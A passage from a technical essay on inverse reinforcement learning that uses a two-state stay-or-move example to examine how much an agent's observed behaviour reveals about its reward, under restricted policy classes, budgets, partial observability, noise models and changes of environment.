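The choice of prior affects coherence as much as it does volume. With the cube and γ = 0.5, stay-stay scores 0.56 and move-move scores 1.15. With a prior under which exactly one reward is positive and the rest are zero, the scores are 0 and 2. Xu and Rivera prefer sparse rewards because they expect such rewards to produce far-sighted agents that pursue a few distant goals. Someone who thinks real agents care a little about many things would prefer another prior and get different scores.

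Xu and Rivera also apply the idea to simple games and to a language model, Llama-2-7B. In a game where a taxi delivers passengers, the coherence score a classifier gave an agent rose for about 10,000 rounds of training and then fell, although the classifier was meant to recognise goal-directed agents. They fine-tuned some copies of Llama with a training signal on one random token per sequence, as an analogue of sparse rewards, and other copies with a signal on every token. They trained a classifier to use internal activations to distinguish the two kinds of copy. On models fine-tuned with a different set of mathematics problems, it ranked one-token models as the sparsest, ten-token models next and all-token models last.

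This is evidence that the two kinds of training leave recognisable traces, but it is much weaker evidence about goals. Nobody drew rewards from a prior over all the goals the model might have, and a classifier can learn to recognise a training method without measuring how many rewards make the resulting behaviour optimal.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) takes a rival approach, treating success on a harder goal as stronger evidence that the agent is pursuing it. In its experiments, optimal policies scored lower on goal-directedness with respect to the true reward as the task became easier. Scores also fell towards zero as policies became more random.

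Coherence counts the rewards that would justify a policy, while this rival measure depends on how few policies would do well on a given reward. The two measures can give different results. An agent that stays put in both states of the stay-or-move example gets a low coherence score at γ = 0.9, because few rewards justify what it does. But if a and c are both high and moving is heavily penalised, staying put is the only policy that never incurs the penalty, and the rival measure counts that kind of success as evidence of a goal.

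### Indifference about rewards or about behaviour

Both sides begin with an observer who has no reason to favour one possibility over another. Turner and colleagues' examples with independent rewards, and the coherence measure, apply this indifference to rewards, while Lazzati and Metelli apply it to policies. An observer generally can't do both, because some policies are optimal for more rewards than others. We can't settle the choice mathematically, because a suitable prior can give the policies any positive fractions.

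Data about other agents could settle which prior to use in a particular case. Suppose we watch ten unrelated agents in the stay-or-move environment, all optimal with γ = 0.9, and none of them follows stay-stay. This has a probability of 75% if their rewards come from the cube and 6% if all four policies are equally likely, so the result would favour the cube by about 13 to 1. If three or four of the agents had followed stay-stay, the evidence would strongly favour equally likely policies. In this test, the prior is a claim about the world that can be wrong, but the test requires agents that are close to optimal and whose environment and discount factor are known.

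Another problem with indifference about policies is that the answer depends on how the observer lists the actions. Suppose that "stay" in state 1 is two buttons that do the same thing and always earn the same reward. There are now six policies instead of four, and four of the six stay in state 1. Giving each policy the same probability raises the chance that the agent stays there from 1/2 to 2/3, although the agent's real choices haven't changed. An observer who is indifferent about rewards and knows that the buttons earn the same amount draws a single reward for both, so the chance of staying doesn't change.

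Indifference about rewards avoids the problem only because this observer knows that the buttons are equivalent. In the limit as γ approaches 1, giving each button its own independent reward in the cube raises the chance of staying in state 1 from 35% to 54%, because the agent then has two chances at a high reward there.

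## What if the agent could choose only from a limited set of policies?

So far the agent has been free to choose any policy. Real agents may be unable to see which state they are in, or may have to keep to a budget. Such an agent can choose its best available policy and still behave differently from an unrestricted agent with the same reward.

### Comparing a policy with its rivals

Let Π be the policy class, the set of policies the agent can choose from. The feasible set of an observed policy π relative to Π contains every reward under which π has at least as high an expected return as each other member of Π. The scaled return is the inner product of the reward R with the policy's occupancy measure μ, so each rival π′ adds one condition:

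R · (μ_π − μ_π′) ≥ 0

This condition is linear in R and has no constant term, so the feasible set is still a convex cone. If the policy class is infinite, the cone may have infinitely many faces and a curved boundary.

With a limited class of policies, the observer's assumption about starting states matters, because the expected return is an average over them. Suppose the agent in the stay-or-move example can't tell its states apart and has to choose between stay-stay and move-move. Let γ = 0.5, b = 1, c = 2 and a = d = 0. Stay-stay is worth 0 from state 1 and 4 from state 2, while move-move is worth 1.33 from state 1 and 0.67 from state 2. Neither policy is best from both states, whereas an unrestricted agent always has a policy that is.

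Letting the agent choose from more policies never enlarges the feasible set. If Π′ contains every policy in Π and more, any reward that makes π at least as good as every policy in Π′ also makes π at least as good as every policy in Π. The feasible set relative to Π′ therefore lies inside the one relative to Π, and its volume fraction can't be larger under any prior.

Suppose K policies in a finite class are each uniquely best for some rewards, and ties have probability zero. Then almost every reward belongs to exactly one of the K feasible sets, so the sets' fractions of the total volume add up to 1 and average 1/K.

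Giving an agent more options can reduce how much its choice reveals on average, because it may choose one of the new policies instead. Suppose the reward has two unknown weights with an isotropic Gaussian prior, and four policies have the feature counts (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Each is best for a quarter of the weights, so observing the choice gives 2 bits of information. Now add a policy with feature counts (10, 0). It is best for 46% of the weights, and the average information falls to 1.72 bits. Observing one of the original policies still leaves no more possible rewards than before, but the agent now often picks the new policy, which leaves nearly half of them.

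Adding some kinds of policy to the class makes no difference. If the agent sees its state and has no constraints, an observer who has compared π with every deterministic policy doesn't also need to consider policies that randomise or depend on the past. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) shows that every history-dependent policy has the same occupancy measure as some randomised policy that looks only at the current state. For example, an agent might flip a coin once in state 1 and then either stay there forever or move to state 2 and stay there. With γ = 0.5, its occupancy measure is the same as if it left state 1 with probability 1/3 at every step and then stayed in state 2.

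A randomised policy's occupancy measure is a weighted average of the occupancy measures of deterministic policies, which are the corners of the polytope. The randomised policy's return is the same weighted average of their returns, so it can't exceed the highest of them.

### Two situations

Suppose an agent faces one of two equally likely situations and chooses between two actions, and its choice has no later consequences. It picks action 1 in both situations. If it can tell the situations apart, action 1 must have the higher reward in each. With independent, identically distributed rewards, this leaves 1/4 of the prior.

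If the agent has to take the same action in both situations, its behaviour shows only that action 1 has the higher total reward, which leaves 1/2 of the volume of possible reward functions. Action 1 could still be terrible in one situation if it is excellent in the other. With k situations, the remaining fraction is 2⁻ᵏ if the agent can tell them all apart and still 1/2 if it can't tell any apart.

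An observer who wrongly believes that the agent can distinguish ten situations therefore claims to have learned 10 bits, when the behaviour provides only 1. The mistaken feasible set lies inside the correct one, so it contains the true reward with probability 1/512, the ratio of their fractions. In general, when the assumed class contains the real one, each excess bit the observer claims halves this probability.

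The same mistake is serious in the stay-or-move example. Suppose the agent starts in either state with equal probability and can't tell them apart. It prefers stay-stay to move-move if a + c ≥ b + d, which holds for half of the cube at any discount factor. An observer who believes all four policies were available keeps 2.9% of the cube at γ = 0.9, and this set excludes the true reward 94% of the time.

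If the observer instead assumes too few options, the feasible set is too large but still contains the true reward, provided that the agent chose optimally and every assumed option was really available.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts with flashy packaging without noticing the other pack on sale. A robot that thinks the shopper compared both packs concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. The correct inference therefore depends on which options the agent considered. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) accounts for this by treating the agent as optimal for the task it believes it faces.

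Freedman and colleagues also simulated people guiding a robot through grids containing lava. When the best route was in both the person's real set of options and the robot's assumed set, assuming too many options tended to make the robot underconfident, and assuming too few made it overconfident. Exact optimality has the opposite effect, because an extra option can only eliminate rewards. Their robot instead assumes a softmax agent, so an extra option makes the observed choice less likely under every reward, but by different amounts, which can bring the probabilities of different rewards closer together.

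They suggest that robots should err towards assuming a large set of options. This advice rests mostly on randomly generated sets, which they acknowledge are unrealistic. In their one test with a realistic bias, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot assumed a larger set. The robot inferred a badly wrong reward and performed worse than it would have if it had assumed the correct set.

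The worst results came when the person's set of options and the set the robot assumed each contained options missing from the other, and only the robot's set contained the best route. Suppose a person has two bad routes and picks the one with slightly less lava. If every alternative the robot considers is shorter and has less lava, it concludes that the person likes long routes and lava.

### When the agent can't see its state

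A memoryless policy chooses actions using only the current observation. If several states look the same, the agent must use the same action probabilities in all of them, and randomising can then help.

Suppose the stay-or-move agent starts in state 1, can't tell the states apart, and moves with probability x at every step. With γ = 0.5, its occupancy measure, in the order a, b, c, d, is

(1 − x², x + x², x − x², x²) / (1 + 2x)

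As x goes from 0 to 1, this traces a curve rather than the straight line between always staying and always moving. If c = 1 and the other rewards are 0, both of those policies earn nothing. The agent would do best to move once and then stay, but it can't observe when it has arrived. Its best memoryless policy is to move with probability about 0.37 at every step.

Because of the randomised rivals, the observer can exclude more rewards after seeing the agent always stay. Comparing this policy with every other value of x gives

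(2 + x)a ≥ (1 + x)b + (1 − x)c + xd

Both sides are linear in x, so the condition holds for every x between 0 and 1 if it holds at both ends. At the ends, the condition becomes 2a ≥ b + c and 3a ≥ 2b + d. If the agent had to choose between always staying and always moving, only the second condition would apply.

The table shows what share of the ball makes each policy best at γ = 0.5.

| What the agent can do | Always stay | Always move | Other policies |
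|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat one action | 50% | 50% | none |
| Also randomise | 41.9% | 43.7% | 14.4% |
| Also remember one bit, or see its state | 41.9% | 29.6% | 28.5% |

One bit of memory works as well here as seeing where it is, because the agent knows where it started. It only needs to remember whether it has moved an odd or even number of times. In the last row, the other policy is to move once and then stay.

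The 14.4% in the middle row is spread over infinitely many randomised policies. Moving with probability 0.37 is optimal only if the rewards satisfy an exact equation, so this policy's feasible set has zero volume. The 1/K rule doesn't apply to this class.

Müller and Montúfar (2021), in *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs*, prove that occupancy measures are always ratios of polynomials in the action probabilities, as they are here. The degree of these polynomials depends on how many states share an observation. Finding the best policy still means maximising a linear function of the occupancy measure, but over a region with polynomial boundaries. Anderson and Montúfar (2026), in *The Value Function Semi-Algebraic Set in POMDPs*, show that a policy can be better than every policy close to it without being the best overall. An observer who checks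 only small changes to the agent's policy may therefore accept rewards for which that policy isn't optimal.

An agent with memory can do better by maintaining a belief, which is a probability for each state based on its past actions and observations. Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, describe such an agent's policy as a finite-state controller. The controller has a fixed number of memory nodes, and each node specifies an action and the next node for each possible observation. An agent with more nodes has more policies to choose from, so the set of rewards that make the same behaviour optimal either shrinks or stays the same.

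The return is still linear in the reward, so each alternative controller gives a linear inequality. But controllers can have any number of nodes, so there are infinitely many alternatives, and a full check would compare them at infinitely many beliefs. Choi and Kim therefore compare the observed controller only with those that deviate from it for a single step, and only at a sample of beliefs that the agent reaches. A controller with two nodes, two actions and two observations has 16 such deviations. Two further methods based on older planning theorems reduce the number to 8 and 4.

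Checking one-step deviations in every state is enough to prove that a policy is optimal under full observation, but it isn't enough here, as Choi and Kim point out for their first method. That method's inequalities define a set that contains the exact feasible set and may be larger, so its volume is an upper bound on the exact set's volume.

### Short planning horizons

A short planning horizon affects the feasible set differently, because it doesn't necessarily remove any policies. Even at γ = 0, each of the four stay-or-move policies is optimal for a quarter of the rewards. The horizon changes which rewards make each policy optimal, so the feasible sets for two horizons usually overlap without either containing the other. For example, stay-move is optimal at γ = 0 but not at γ = 0.5 when a = 1, d = 10 and b = c = 0. The reverse is true when a = 2, c = 0.5 and b = d = 0.

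Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, nevertheless describe the horizon as controlling the class of policies that are optimal for at least one reward. They state that this class grows with the discount factor, starting from a single policy at γ = 0. That can be true only if the action with the highest immediate reward in each state is fixed in advance. Otherwise, all four stay-or-move policies already belong to the class at γ = 0. They themselves note that any policy could be optimal if rewards were arbitrary. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports a similar result by Jiang and colleagues for a known reward, where the number of policies grows from 1 to as many as mⁿ.

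Xu and colleagues argue that an observer with little data should assume a shorter horizon than the agent's real one, to avoid overfitting. They tested this on four grid tasks with a true discount factor of 0.99. In every task, the inferred policy disagreed with the agent's in the fewest states when the assumed discount factor was below 0.99.

This is evidence about predicting actions in the same environment. It doesn't show that the inferred reward is closer to the true one. Skalse and Abate prove that even a slightly wrong discount factor can lead to very large errors in the reward. For example, a = 2, b = −10, c = 10 and d = 20 is the original stay-or-move reward after potential shaping. It makes stay-move optimal at γ = 0.5, but at γ = 0.6 the agent would do better to stay in state 2 for another step, so an observer who assumed 0.6 would exclude this reward.

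An observer who doesn't know the discount factor can accept any reward that explains the behaviour for some value of γ, which is how Xu and colleagues define the feasible set. For stay-move, the conditions at a given γ are

a − b ≥ γ(d − a) and d − c ≥ γ(d − a)

The conditions are easiest to satisfy at γ = 0 if d is at least a, and as γ approaches 1 otherwise. The rewards that satisfy them for at least one γ fill 41/96 of the cube, or 42.7%, compared with 28.7% when the observer knows that γ = 0.5.

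This larger set is no longer convex. The rewards (0, 0, 1, 1), listed in the order a, b, c, d, explain stay-move at γ = 0, and (1, 1.5, 0.5, 0) explain it at γ = 0.5. Their sum, (1, 1.5, 1.5, 1), doesn't explain it at any discount factor, because the agent would always prefer to go to state 2 and stay there.

An agent with a short horizon sometimes does as well as one with no limit. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) defines an effective planning window as the smallest number of steps of lookahead that makes an agent's choices fully optimal. (The paper uses "effective horizon" for a different quantity.) Looking slightly further than this window can make the agent's choices worse again. The window also depends on the reward, so an observer who doesn't yet know the reward can't use it to rule out an effect of the horizon.

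### Budgets

An agent may also have to keep the expected amount of something, such as fuel used or time spent in a dangerous area, within a limit. Its policy class then contains only the policies that meet that limit.

Suppose each move in the stay-or-move example uses one unit of fuel, and the budget limits the discounted frequency of moving to 1/8. The agent starts in either state with equal probability, γ = 0.5, a = 2 and the other rewards are 0. Without this limit, stay-move would be optimal, but it moves with a discounted frequency of 1/4. The best policy within the budget is to stay in state 1 and leave state 2 with probability 1/3 at each step.

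An observer who doesn't know about the budget sees the agent randomise in state 2 and concludes that staying and leaving are equally good there, so 2c = a + d. The set of rewards that satisfy this equation has zero volume and excludes the true reward, for which 2c is 0 and a + d is 2. An observer who knows about the budget requires only that 2c ≤ a + d and b + 3c ≤ 3a + d, which leaves 43.3% of the ball.

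Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove in general that, for an exactly optimal agent, every consistent reward is the sum of a shaping term, penalties on unused actions, and non-negative multiples of the costs whose budgets the agent fully uses. Adding λ times such a cost to the reward, where λ ≥ 0, raises the observed policy's return by λ times the budget. No allowed policy can exceed the budget, so no other policy's return rises by more, and the observed policy remains optimal. In the stay-or-move example, the observer can therefore raise b and d together by any amount.

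Without a budget, each extra action the agent randomises over reduces the dimension of the feasible set by one. Here the added cost direction restores the missing dimension. *On the Feinberg-Piunovskiy Theorem and its extension to chattering policies* (2025) shows that with several constraints on expected costs, the corners of the set of occupancy measures that satisfy them come from policies that mix at most one more choice than there are constraints. Randomising may therefore be the only way for an agent with a budget to do its best, rather than a sign of indifference.

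A budget that the agent doesn't fully use up has no effect on the feasible set. If a policy that exceeds the budget had a higher return, the agent could have done better by using some of its leftover budget to follow that policy with a small probability. In the example, stay-stay uses no fuel, so observing it leaves 13.4% of the ball with or without the budget.

An observer who ignores the budget can still find a reward that fits, such as a = 2, b = −2, c = 0 and d = −2. This reward replaces the fuel limit with a penalty of 2 for every move, and it makes the agent's behaviour optimal as long as the budget stays the same. If someone removes the budget, the real agent will leave state 2 at the first opportunity, while an agent with the inferred reward will still be indifferent between leaving and staying.

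## What if the agent is noisy or randomises?

The agent with the fuel budget randomised because randomising was the best it could do. Other agents randomise because they make mistakes or have only weak preferences. The volume fraction then stops being useful, because the set of rewards that fit a randomised policy usually has zero volume.

### Each extra action removes a dimension

An unconstrained, exactly optimal agent randomises only between equally good actions, so each extra action it uses in a state turns an inequality into an equation and reduces the feasible set's dimension by one. If the stay-or-move agent randomises only in state 2, the set has three dimensions instead of four. If it randomises in both states, the set is just the two-dimensional plane of shaping directions.

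The feasible set does not depend on how often the agent uses each action. An agent that leaves state 2 half the time has the same feasible set as one that leaves it 99% of the time.

This is a strange conclusion to draw from the 99%. It seems more likely that the agent prefers to leave and occasionally slips, but the observer can infer this only with a model in which the frequencies are evidence about the reward.

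### Two models of noise

A maximum causal entropy agent maximises its discounted reward plus a bonus for being unpredictable. At each step the bonus is λ times the entropy of its action probabilities, −Σ π(u | s) log π(u | s), where log is the natural logarithm. The number λ > 0 is often called the temperature, and a higher temperature makes the agent more random. The best policy is

π(u | s) = exp((Q(s, u) − V(s))/λ)

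Here V and Q include the future bonuses, and V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s, u)/λ), summing over actions. Taking logarithms and writing out Q gives

R(s, u) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, u)V(s′) + λ log π(u | s)

Cao and colleagues prove that the observer can choose any V and get exactly one reward that explains the policy. To show that the chosen V is the agent's value function, they look at the state where the agent's true value exceeds V by the most. The equations imply that this excess is at most γ times itself, so it can't be positive. The same argument rules out a shortfall.

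The other standard model applies a softmax to the optimal action values:

π(u | s) ∝ exp(Q*(s, u)/λ)

Q* is the ordinary action value of an agent that makes no mistakes after the current step. The most probable action in each state therefore has an advantage of zero, and the formula for the reward becomes

R(s, u) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, u)V(s′) + λ log(π(u | s)/max π(· | s))

The models differ in whether the agent allows for its own future randomness. Skalse and Abate give the example of a traveller who takes a direct train instead of a slightly faster route with connections that are easy to miss. The entropy bonus roughly captures this caution. A softmax agent would compare the routes as if it would never miss a train.

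### What a known temperature reveals

Both formulas have the same form as the value-and-advantage formula for an optimal agent, except that the action probabilities and the temperature now fix the advantages of untaken actions, which could previously be any negative numbers. Only the n numbers in V remain free, so the feasible set is a flat n-dimensional set parallel to the shaping directions. Cao and colleagues confirm the dimension by subtracting the n(m − 1) independent probabilities in the policy from the nm unknown rewards, which leaves n.

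In the original stay-or-move reward, where a = 2 and the rest are 0, the advantages are −3 for moving in state 1 and −1 for staying in state 2. A softmax agent with λ = 1 stays in state 1 with probability 95.3% and moves from state 2 with probability 73.1%. The probability of moving divided by that of staying is e⁻³ in state 1, and the probability of staying divided by that of moving is e⁻¹ in state 2, so an observer who knows λ can calculate both advantages.

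If the observer doesn't know λ, it can infer only that the first advantage is three times the second. This adds one dimension to the feasible set, unless the agent chooses uniformly at random in every state, which implies equal action values at any temperature. In the (p, q) plane used earlier, whose axes are these two advantages, the cases look like this:

| Assumed agent | Observed behaviour | Set in the (p, q) plane | Dimensions of the feasible set |
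|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly optimal | stay-move | a quadrant | 4 |
| Exactly optimal | stays in state 1, mixes in state 2 | a half-line | 3 |
| Exactly optimal | mixes in both states | the origin | 2 |
| Softmax, λ unknown | 95.3% and 73.1% | a half-line through (−3, −1) | 3 |
| Softmax, λ known | 95.3% and 73.1% | the point (−3, −1) | 2 |

An observer who instead assumes maximum causal entropy, with the same frequencies and λ = 1, gets the point (−3.13, −1.13). The agent's choices are more random in state 2, so under this model it collects a larger entropy bonus there. Because the agent avoids state 2 despite the bonus, this observer infers slightly lower rewards there than the softmax observer does.

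The observer learns less from some other forms of noise. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the entropy bonus is what makes the reward identifiable up to shaping, and that it may not be identifiable to this extent with other bonuses. With some of these, such as the sparse Tsallis entropy, the agent gives bad actions a probability of exactly zero. The observer then learns only an upper limit on the reward of an unused action, as with an optimal agent.

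### Volumes in fewer dimensions

One response is to measure the n-dimensional volume of the feasible set instead. Lazzati and Metelli show that in the cube this volume also differs between policies. Their example has one state, two actions with rewards between −1 and 1, and λ = 1. Under both noise models, the difference between the rewards then equals the logarithm of the ratio of the action probabilities, so the feasible set is a diagonal line through a square.

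If the agent picks each action half the time, the line runs between opposite corners of the square and has length 2√2, or about 2.83. If it picks the first action a third of the time, the line shifts sideways by log 2, and the part inside the square is only about 1.85 long. (Lazzati and Metelli give the lengths as 2 and 2 − log 2 because they measure along one axis.) If the agent picks either action more than 88% of the time, the line misses the square.

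Averaging over all possible transition probabilities removed these differences for deterministic policies, but it doesn't here because there is only one state. Every action leads back to that state, so there is only one environment to average over.

Lazzati and Metelli again construct a region in which every policy's feasible set has the same volume, which is easier in the noisy case than in the deterministic one. For maximum causal entropy, they require every value to lie between −C₁ and C₁ and every advantage to be at least −C₂, where both include the entropy bonus. Each policy's feasible set inside this region comes from applying the same linear map to the same box of values, then shifting the result by λ log π(u | s). The shift doesn't change the volume, so the values don't need a separate bound for each policy.

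The bound on advantages, C₂, must be loose enough to include every policy being compared. If no action has a probability below π_min, then C₂ ≥ λ log(1/π_min) is enough for both the maximum causal entropy and softmax models. For softmax, Lazzati and Metelli state the weaker condition C₂ ≥ λ log(1/(mπ_min)), which isn't sufficient. Suppose there are two actions, π_min = 0.1 and λ = 1. Their condition allows C₂ = 1.7, but a policy that chooses one action 90% of the time implies an advantage of −log 9, or about −2.2, for the other. The region therefore excludes this policy, while including the one that chooses each action half the time. Their proof uses a lower bound of 1/m on the largest action probability in a state, but it needs an upper bound.

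Equal volumes don't make all action probabilities equally likely. In the one-state example under maximum causal entropy, a uniform draw from the region makes the log odds of the first action uniformly distributed, rather than its probability. If that probability can range from 0.1 to 0.9, it is as likely to fall between 0.8 and 0.9 as between 0.4 and 0.6, although the second range is twice as wide. A deterministic policy's volume fraction was the probability of seeing that policy, but a noisy policy's lower-dimensional volume gives at most a probability density, which depends on how the observer describes the policy, for example by its probabilities or by its log odds.

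### Comparing different models

We can't compare the length of a line with the area of a square, so we first compare the sets' dimensions. We can then rank sets of the same dimension by volume, if the observer has chosen a region and coordinates.

But comparing dimensions makes noisy agents look infinitely informative. Under a continuous prior, the rewards consistent with an exact noisy policy have probability zero, so the information gained, −log₂ 0, is infinite. This assumes that the observer knows the action probabilities exactly. With a finite number of observations, the feasible set has full dimension.

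In the stay-or-move example, suppose the observer knows that λ = 1 and sees 360 choices in each state. Two standard errors are then about 0.5 for the advantage in state 1 and 0.25 in state 2. Under a Gaussian prior in which each reward has a standard deviation of 1, rewards whose advantages are within these margins of −3 and −1 have a total probability of 0.9%, which amounts to 6.8 bits of information. An exactly optimal agent that follows stay-move provides 1.81 bits. The observer learns more from the noisy agent because its mistakes show how much it prefers one action to another, not just which one it prefers. Four times as many observations would halve both margins and add 2 bits.

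The result now depends on the scale of the prior. If each reward had a standard deviation of 10, the same observations would provide 11.5 bits. The scale made no difference for an exactly optimal agent because the feasible set was a cone, but here the remaining rewards lie in a small patch around a point.

Rare mistakes take many observations to measure. In Lazzati and Metelli's guarantee for estimating the average reward in their region, the number of trajectories grows with the inverse of π_min and with the inverse square of the allowed error. If the stay-or-move rewards were ten times larger, the advantages would be −30 and −10, and 360 choices in each state would almost certainly include no mistakes. The observer could then conclude only that each mistake has a probability below about 0.8%, so both advantages are below about −4.8, which is again a quadrant but shifted away from the origin.

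Allowing the agent to be nearly optimal also restores the volume. Suppose the observer accepts any reward under which the policy's value in every state is within ε of the best possible. Take the agent that stays in state 1 and, in state 2, stays or leaves with equal probability. If leaving is better (q < 0), each stay reduces the agent's return by −q, and the total expected loss from state 2 is −2q/3. If staying is better (q > 0), the loss is 4q/3. The constraint q = 0 therefore widens to −3ε/2 ≤ q ≤ 3ε/4. With ε = 0.1 and the same Gaussian prior, the feasible set has a probability of about 4%.

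The drawback is that the feasible sets now overlap, since every policy is nearly optimal if the rewards are small enough. Their volume fractions therefore no longer add up to 1, and a policy's fraction is no longer the probability of observing it. To get that probability, the observer must also assume how the agent chooses among nearly optimal policies.

### Assuming the wrong model

An observer who assumes exact optimality sees the softmax agent above take both actions in both states, and so concludes that the agent is indifferent between all policies. The resulting feasible set is as small as the softmax observer's, but it excludes the true reward.

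It is also a mistake to apply a noisy model to an agent that never takes some action, because the model then requires a reward of minus infinity. Lazzati and Metelli avoid this by raising very low observed frequencies to a chosen minimum. For stay-move, a minimum of 1% makes the advantage of each untaken action about −4.6, and a minimum of 0.1% makes it about −6.9, so the inferred size of the preference depends on the observer's choice of minimum, not on the agent.

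Skalse and Abate work out which errors in the behavioural model are harmless. If a noisy model is correct, all the rewards that fit the observed behaviour rank all policies in the same way, as long as the environment stays the same. A wrong temperature doesn't change this ranking, because it only rescales the reward. If the observer assumes λ = 2 in the example, it infers advantages of −6 and −2. The feasible set then excludes the true reward, but every reward in it still ranks the policies correctly. A wrong temperature is the only error in a noisy model that is always harmless in this sense.

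If the observer only wants to know which policies are optimal, the softmax model is safe for a wider range of agents, namely any that give every action some probability and give the best actions the highest probability. A maximum causal entropy agent doesn't always do this. Suppose such an agent with λ = 1 and γ = 0.5 stays in state 1 with probability 95% and stays in state 2 with probability 60%. The softmax observer concludes that stay-stay is optimal. But the agent's behaviour is consistent with the rewards a = 2.95, b = 0.00, c = 2.49 and d = 2.08, under which staying in state 2 forever is worth 4.98, and moving to state 1 and staying there is worth 5.03. The agent stays in state 2 more often than it leaves only because it collects more of the entropy bonus there than in state 1.

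The optimality model tolerates no errors by Skalse and Abate's criteria. Even when the model is correct, the agent's behaviour usually doesn't reveal how it ranks all policies, because seeing the best of three actions doesn't show which of the other two is worse.

Small errors in the observed policy can be serious too. If an agent picks one of two actions 50.1% of the time and the observer estimates 49.9%, the inferred preference is reversed. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous behavioural model is safe from such reversals. Their proof relies on rewards close to zero, though, and they suggest excluding these by setting a minimum size for the reward. A minimum size would not help with errors about the environment. Under all three standard models, slightly wrong transition probabilities can lead to very large errors in the reward.

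### Assuming a simpler reward

Even when the noise model is correct, the n shaping dimensions remain. Observing the agent under two discount factors can remove most of them, and so can assuming some structure for the reward.

Consider a maximum causal entropy agent that acts for only two steps in the stay-or-move environment, with λ = 1 and nothing to gain afterwards. If the rewards can change between the steps, there are eight unknown rewards and four action probabilities, so four dimensions remain free. If the rewards stay the same, the last step reveals a − b and c − d, because the agent has no future to consider. On the first step the agent also considers where it will end up, so its choices reveal how much better one state is than the other. This fixes a − c, leaving only a constant added to all four rewards unknown. Cao and colleagues give general conditions under which only such a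 constant remains unknown, and these depend on how varied the paths through the environment are.

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, let the reward change over time and look for a sequence of rewards that explains the behaviour with as few changes as possible. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step, extending the current interval for as long as a single reward can explain all the behaviour in it, and then starts a new interval. They prove that this gives the smallest possible number of changes and runs in polynomial time.

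Shehab and colleagues also consider rewards built from a small number of unknown features whose weights change over time. If each column of a matrix lists the rewards at one time step, the number of features needed is the rank of the matrix. Minimising rank is hard in general, so they use a convex approximation, which is easier to solve but doesn't always find the smallest number of features.

Neither assumption guarantees a unique reward, because several sequences can have the same number of changes or features. We also can't prove from the behaviour that the reward is simple, since a more complicated reward always fits as well, but we can sometimes rule a simple reward out. In the two-step example, four probabilities determine only three differences between rewards, which leaves one probability as a check. If the rewards stay constant, the log-odds of staying must change by equal and opposite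 amounts in the two states between the first step and the last, so any other result means the rewards changed.

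## How does the environment change what is left open?

An agent may keep the same reward function when its environment changes. Each environment has its own transition probabilities and discount factor, so it gives its own inequalities and cone of rewards. A reward that explains the agent's behaviour in several environments must lie in all of their cones, so the feasible set is the intersection of those cones. This is still a convex cone with flat faces, and under any single prior, its volume fraction can't exceed that of any individual cone.

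### One agent, two discount factors

Suppose an observer watches the stay-or-move agent twice, once when the task ends after a single step (γ = 0) and once when it goes on for a very long time (γ near 1). The agent follows stay-move both times. At γ = 0 this requires b ≤ a and c ≤ d, which leaves 1/4 of the cube. Near γ = 1 it requires b + d ≤ 2a and c ≤ a, which leaves 17/48. The two observations together require

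b ≤ min(a, 2a − d) and c ≤ min(a, d)

Where d ≤ a, these limits are a and d, and integrating their product over this part of the cube gives 1/8. Where d > a, the limits are 2a − d (or zero if negative) and a, and the integral is 5/96. The total is 17/96, or 17.7%. An observer who sees stay-move once without knowing the discount factor is left with 42.7%, as calculated earlier, because a reward then only has to lie in at least one of the cones.

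Separately, the observations provide 2 bits and 1.5 bits. Together they provide 2.5 bits, because an agent that follows stay-move at one discount factor is likely to follow it at the other. The table shows how much of the cube each pair of policies leaves. (Stay-stay has no column because it has zero volume near γ = 1.)

| Policy at γ = 0 | stay-move near γ = 1 | move-stay near γ = 1 | move-move near γ = 1 |
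|---|---|---|---|
| stay-stay | 12.5% | 12.5% | 0% |
| stay-move | 17.7% | 3.1% | 4.2% |
| move-stay | 3.1% | 17.7% | 4.2% |
| move-move | 2.1% | 2.1% | 20.8% |

The observer learns most when the agent's behaviour changes unexpectedly. Seeing an agent switch from stay-move to move-stay as it becomes more patient gives 5 bits of information about its reward. On average, observing the agent at both discount factors gives 3.03 bits, compared with 2 for γ = 0 alone and 1.58 for γ near 1 alone.

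### Changes that leave shaping hidden

Changing the available actions can also narrow down the reward. For example, blocking "stay" in state 1 separates the two stay-move agents compared at the start. With γ = 0.5, an agent then stays in state 2 if 3c ≥ b + 2d. The boundary 3c = b + 2d divides the stay-move cone, which fills 28.5% of the ball, into a part where the agent settles in state 2 (8.1% of the ball) and a part where it keeps moving (20.4%).

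Blocking actions cannot distinguish a reward from a version of it with potential shaping added. The remaining actions have the same consequences as before, so shaping still doesn't change how policies rank. The original reward and its shaped version with b = 3, c = −3 and d = −6 therefore give the same behaviour whichever actions we block. Changing the discount factor does distinguish them. At γ = 0, the agent with the original reward stays in state 1, while the agent with the shaped reward moves, because its immediate reward is 3 for moving and 2 for staying.

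The shaping directions depend on the transition probabilities and the discount factor, so two environments that differ in either may have different shaping directions. The intersection of their cones contains only the directions they share, which always include adding a constant to every reward.

### Choosing the environments

Amin and Singh ask how much an experimenter could learn by choosing the environments. They first let the experimenter set any transition probabilities on a fixed set of n states, where rewards depend only on the state. They show that on the order of log(n/ε) experiments determine the reward to within ε after rescaling it to run from 0 to 1.

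The method first finds the best and worst states. The experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay or move to the other state in its pair. This is the stay-or-move environment with state-only rewards. The agent's choice shows which state is at least as good as the other. One experiment can test every pair at once and eliminate half of the candidates for best state, so finding the best of n states takes about log₂ n experiments. The same procedure finds the worst.

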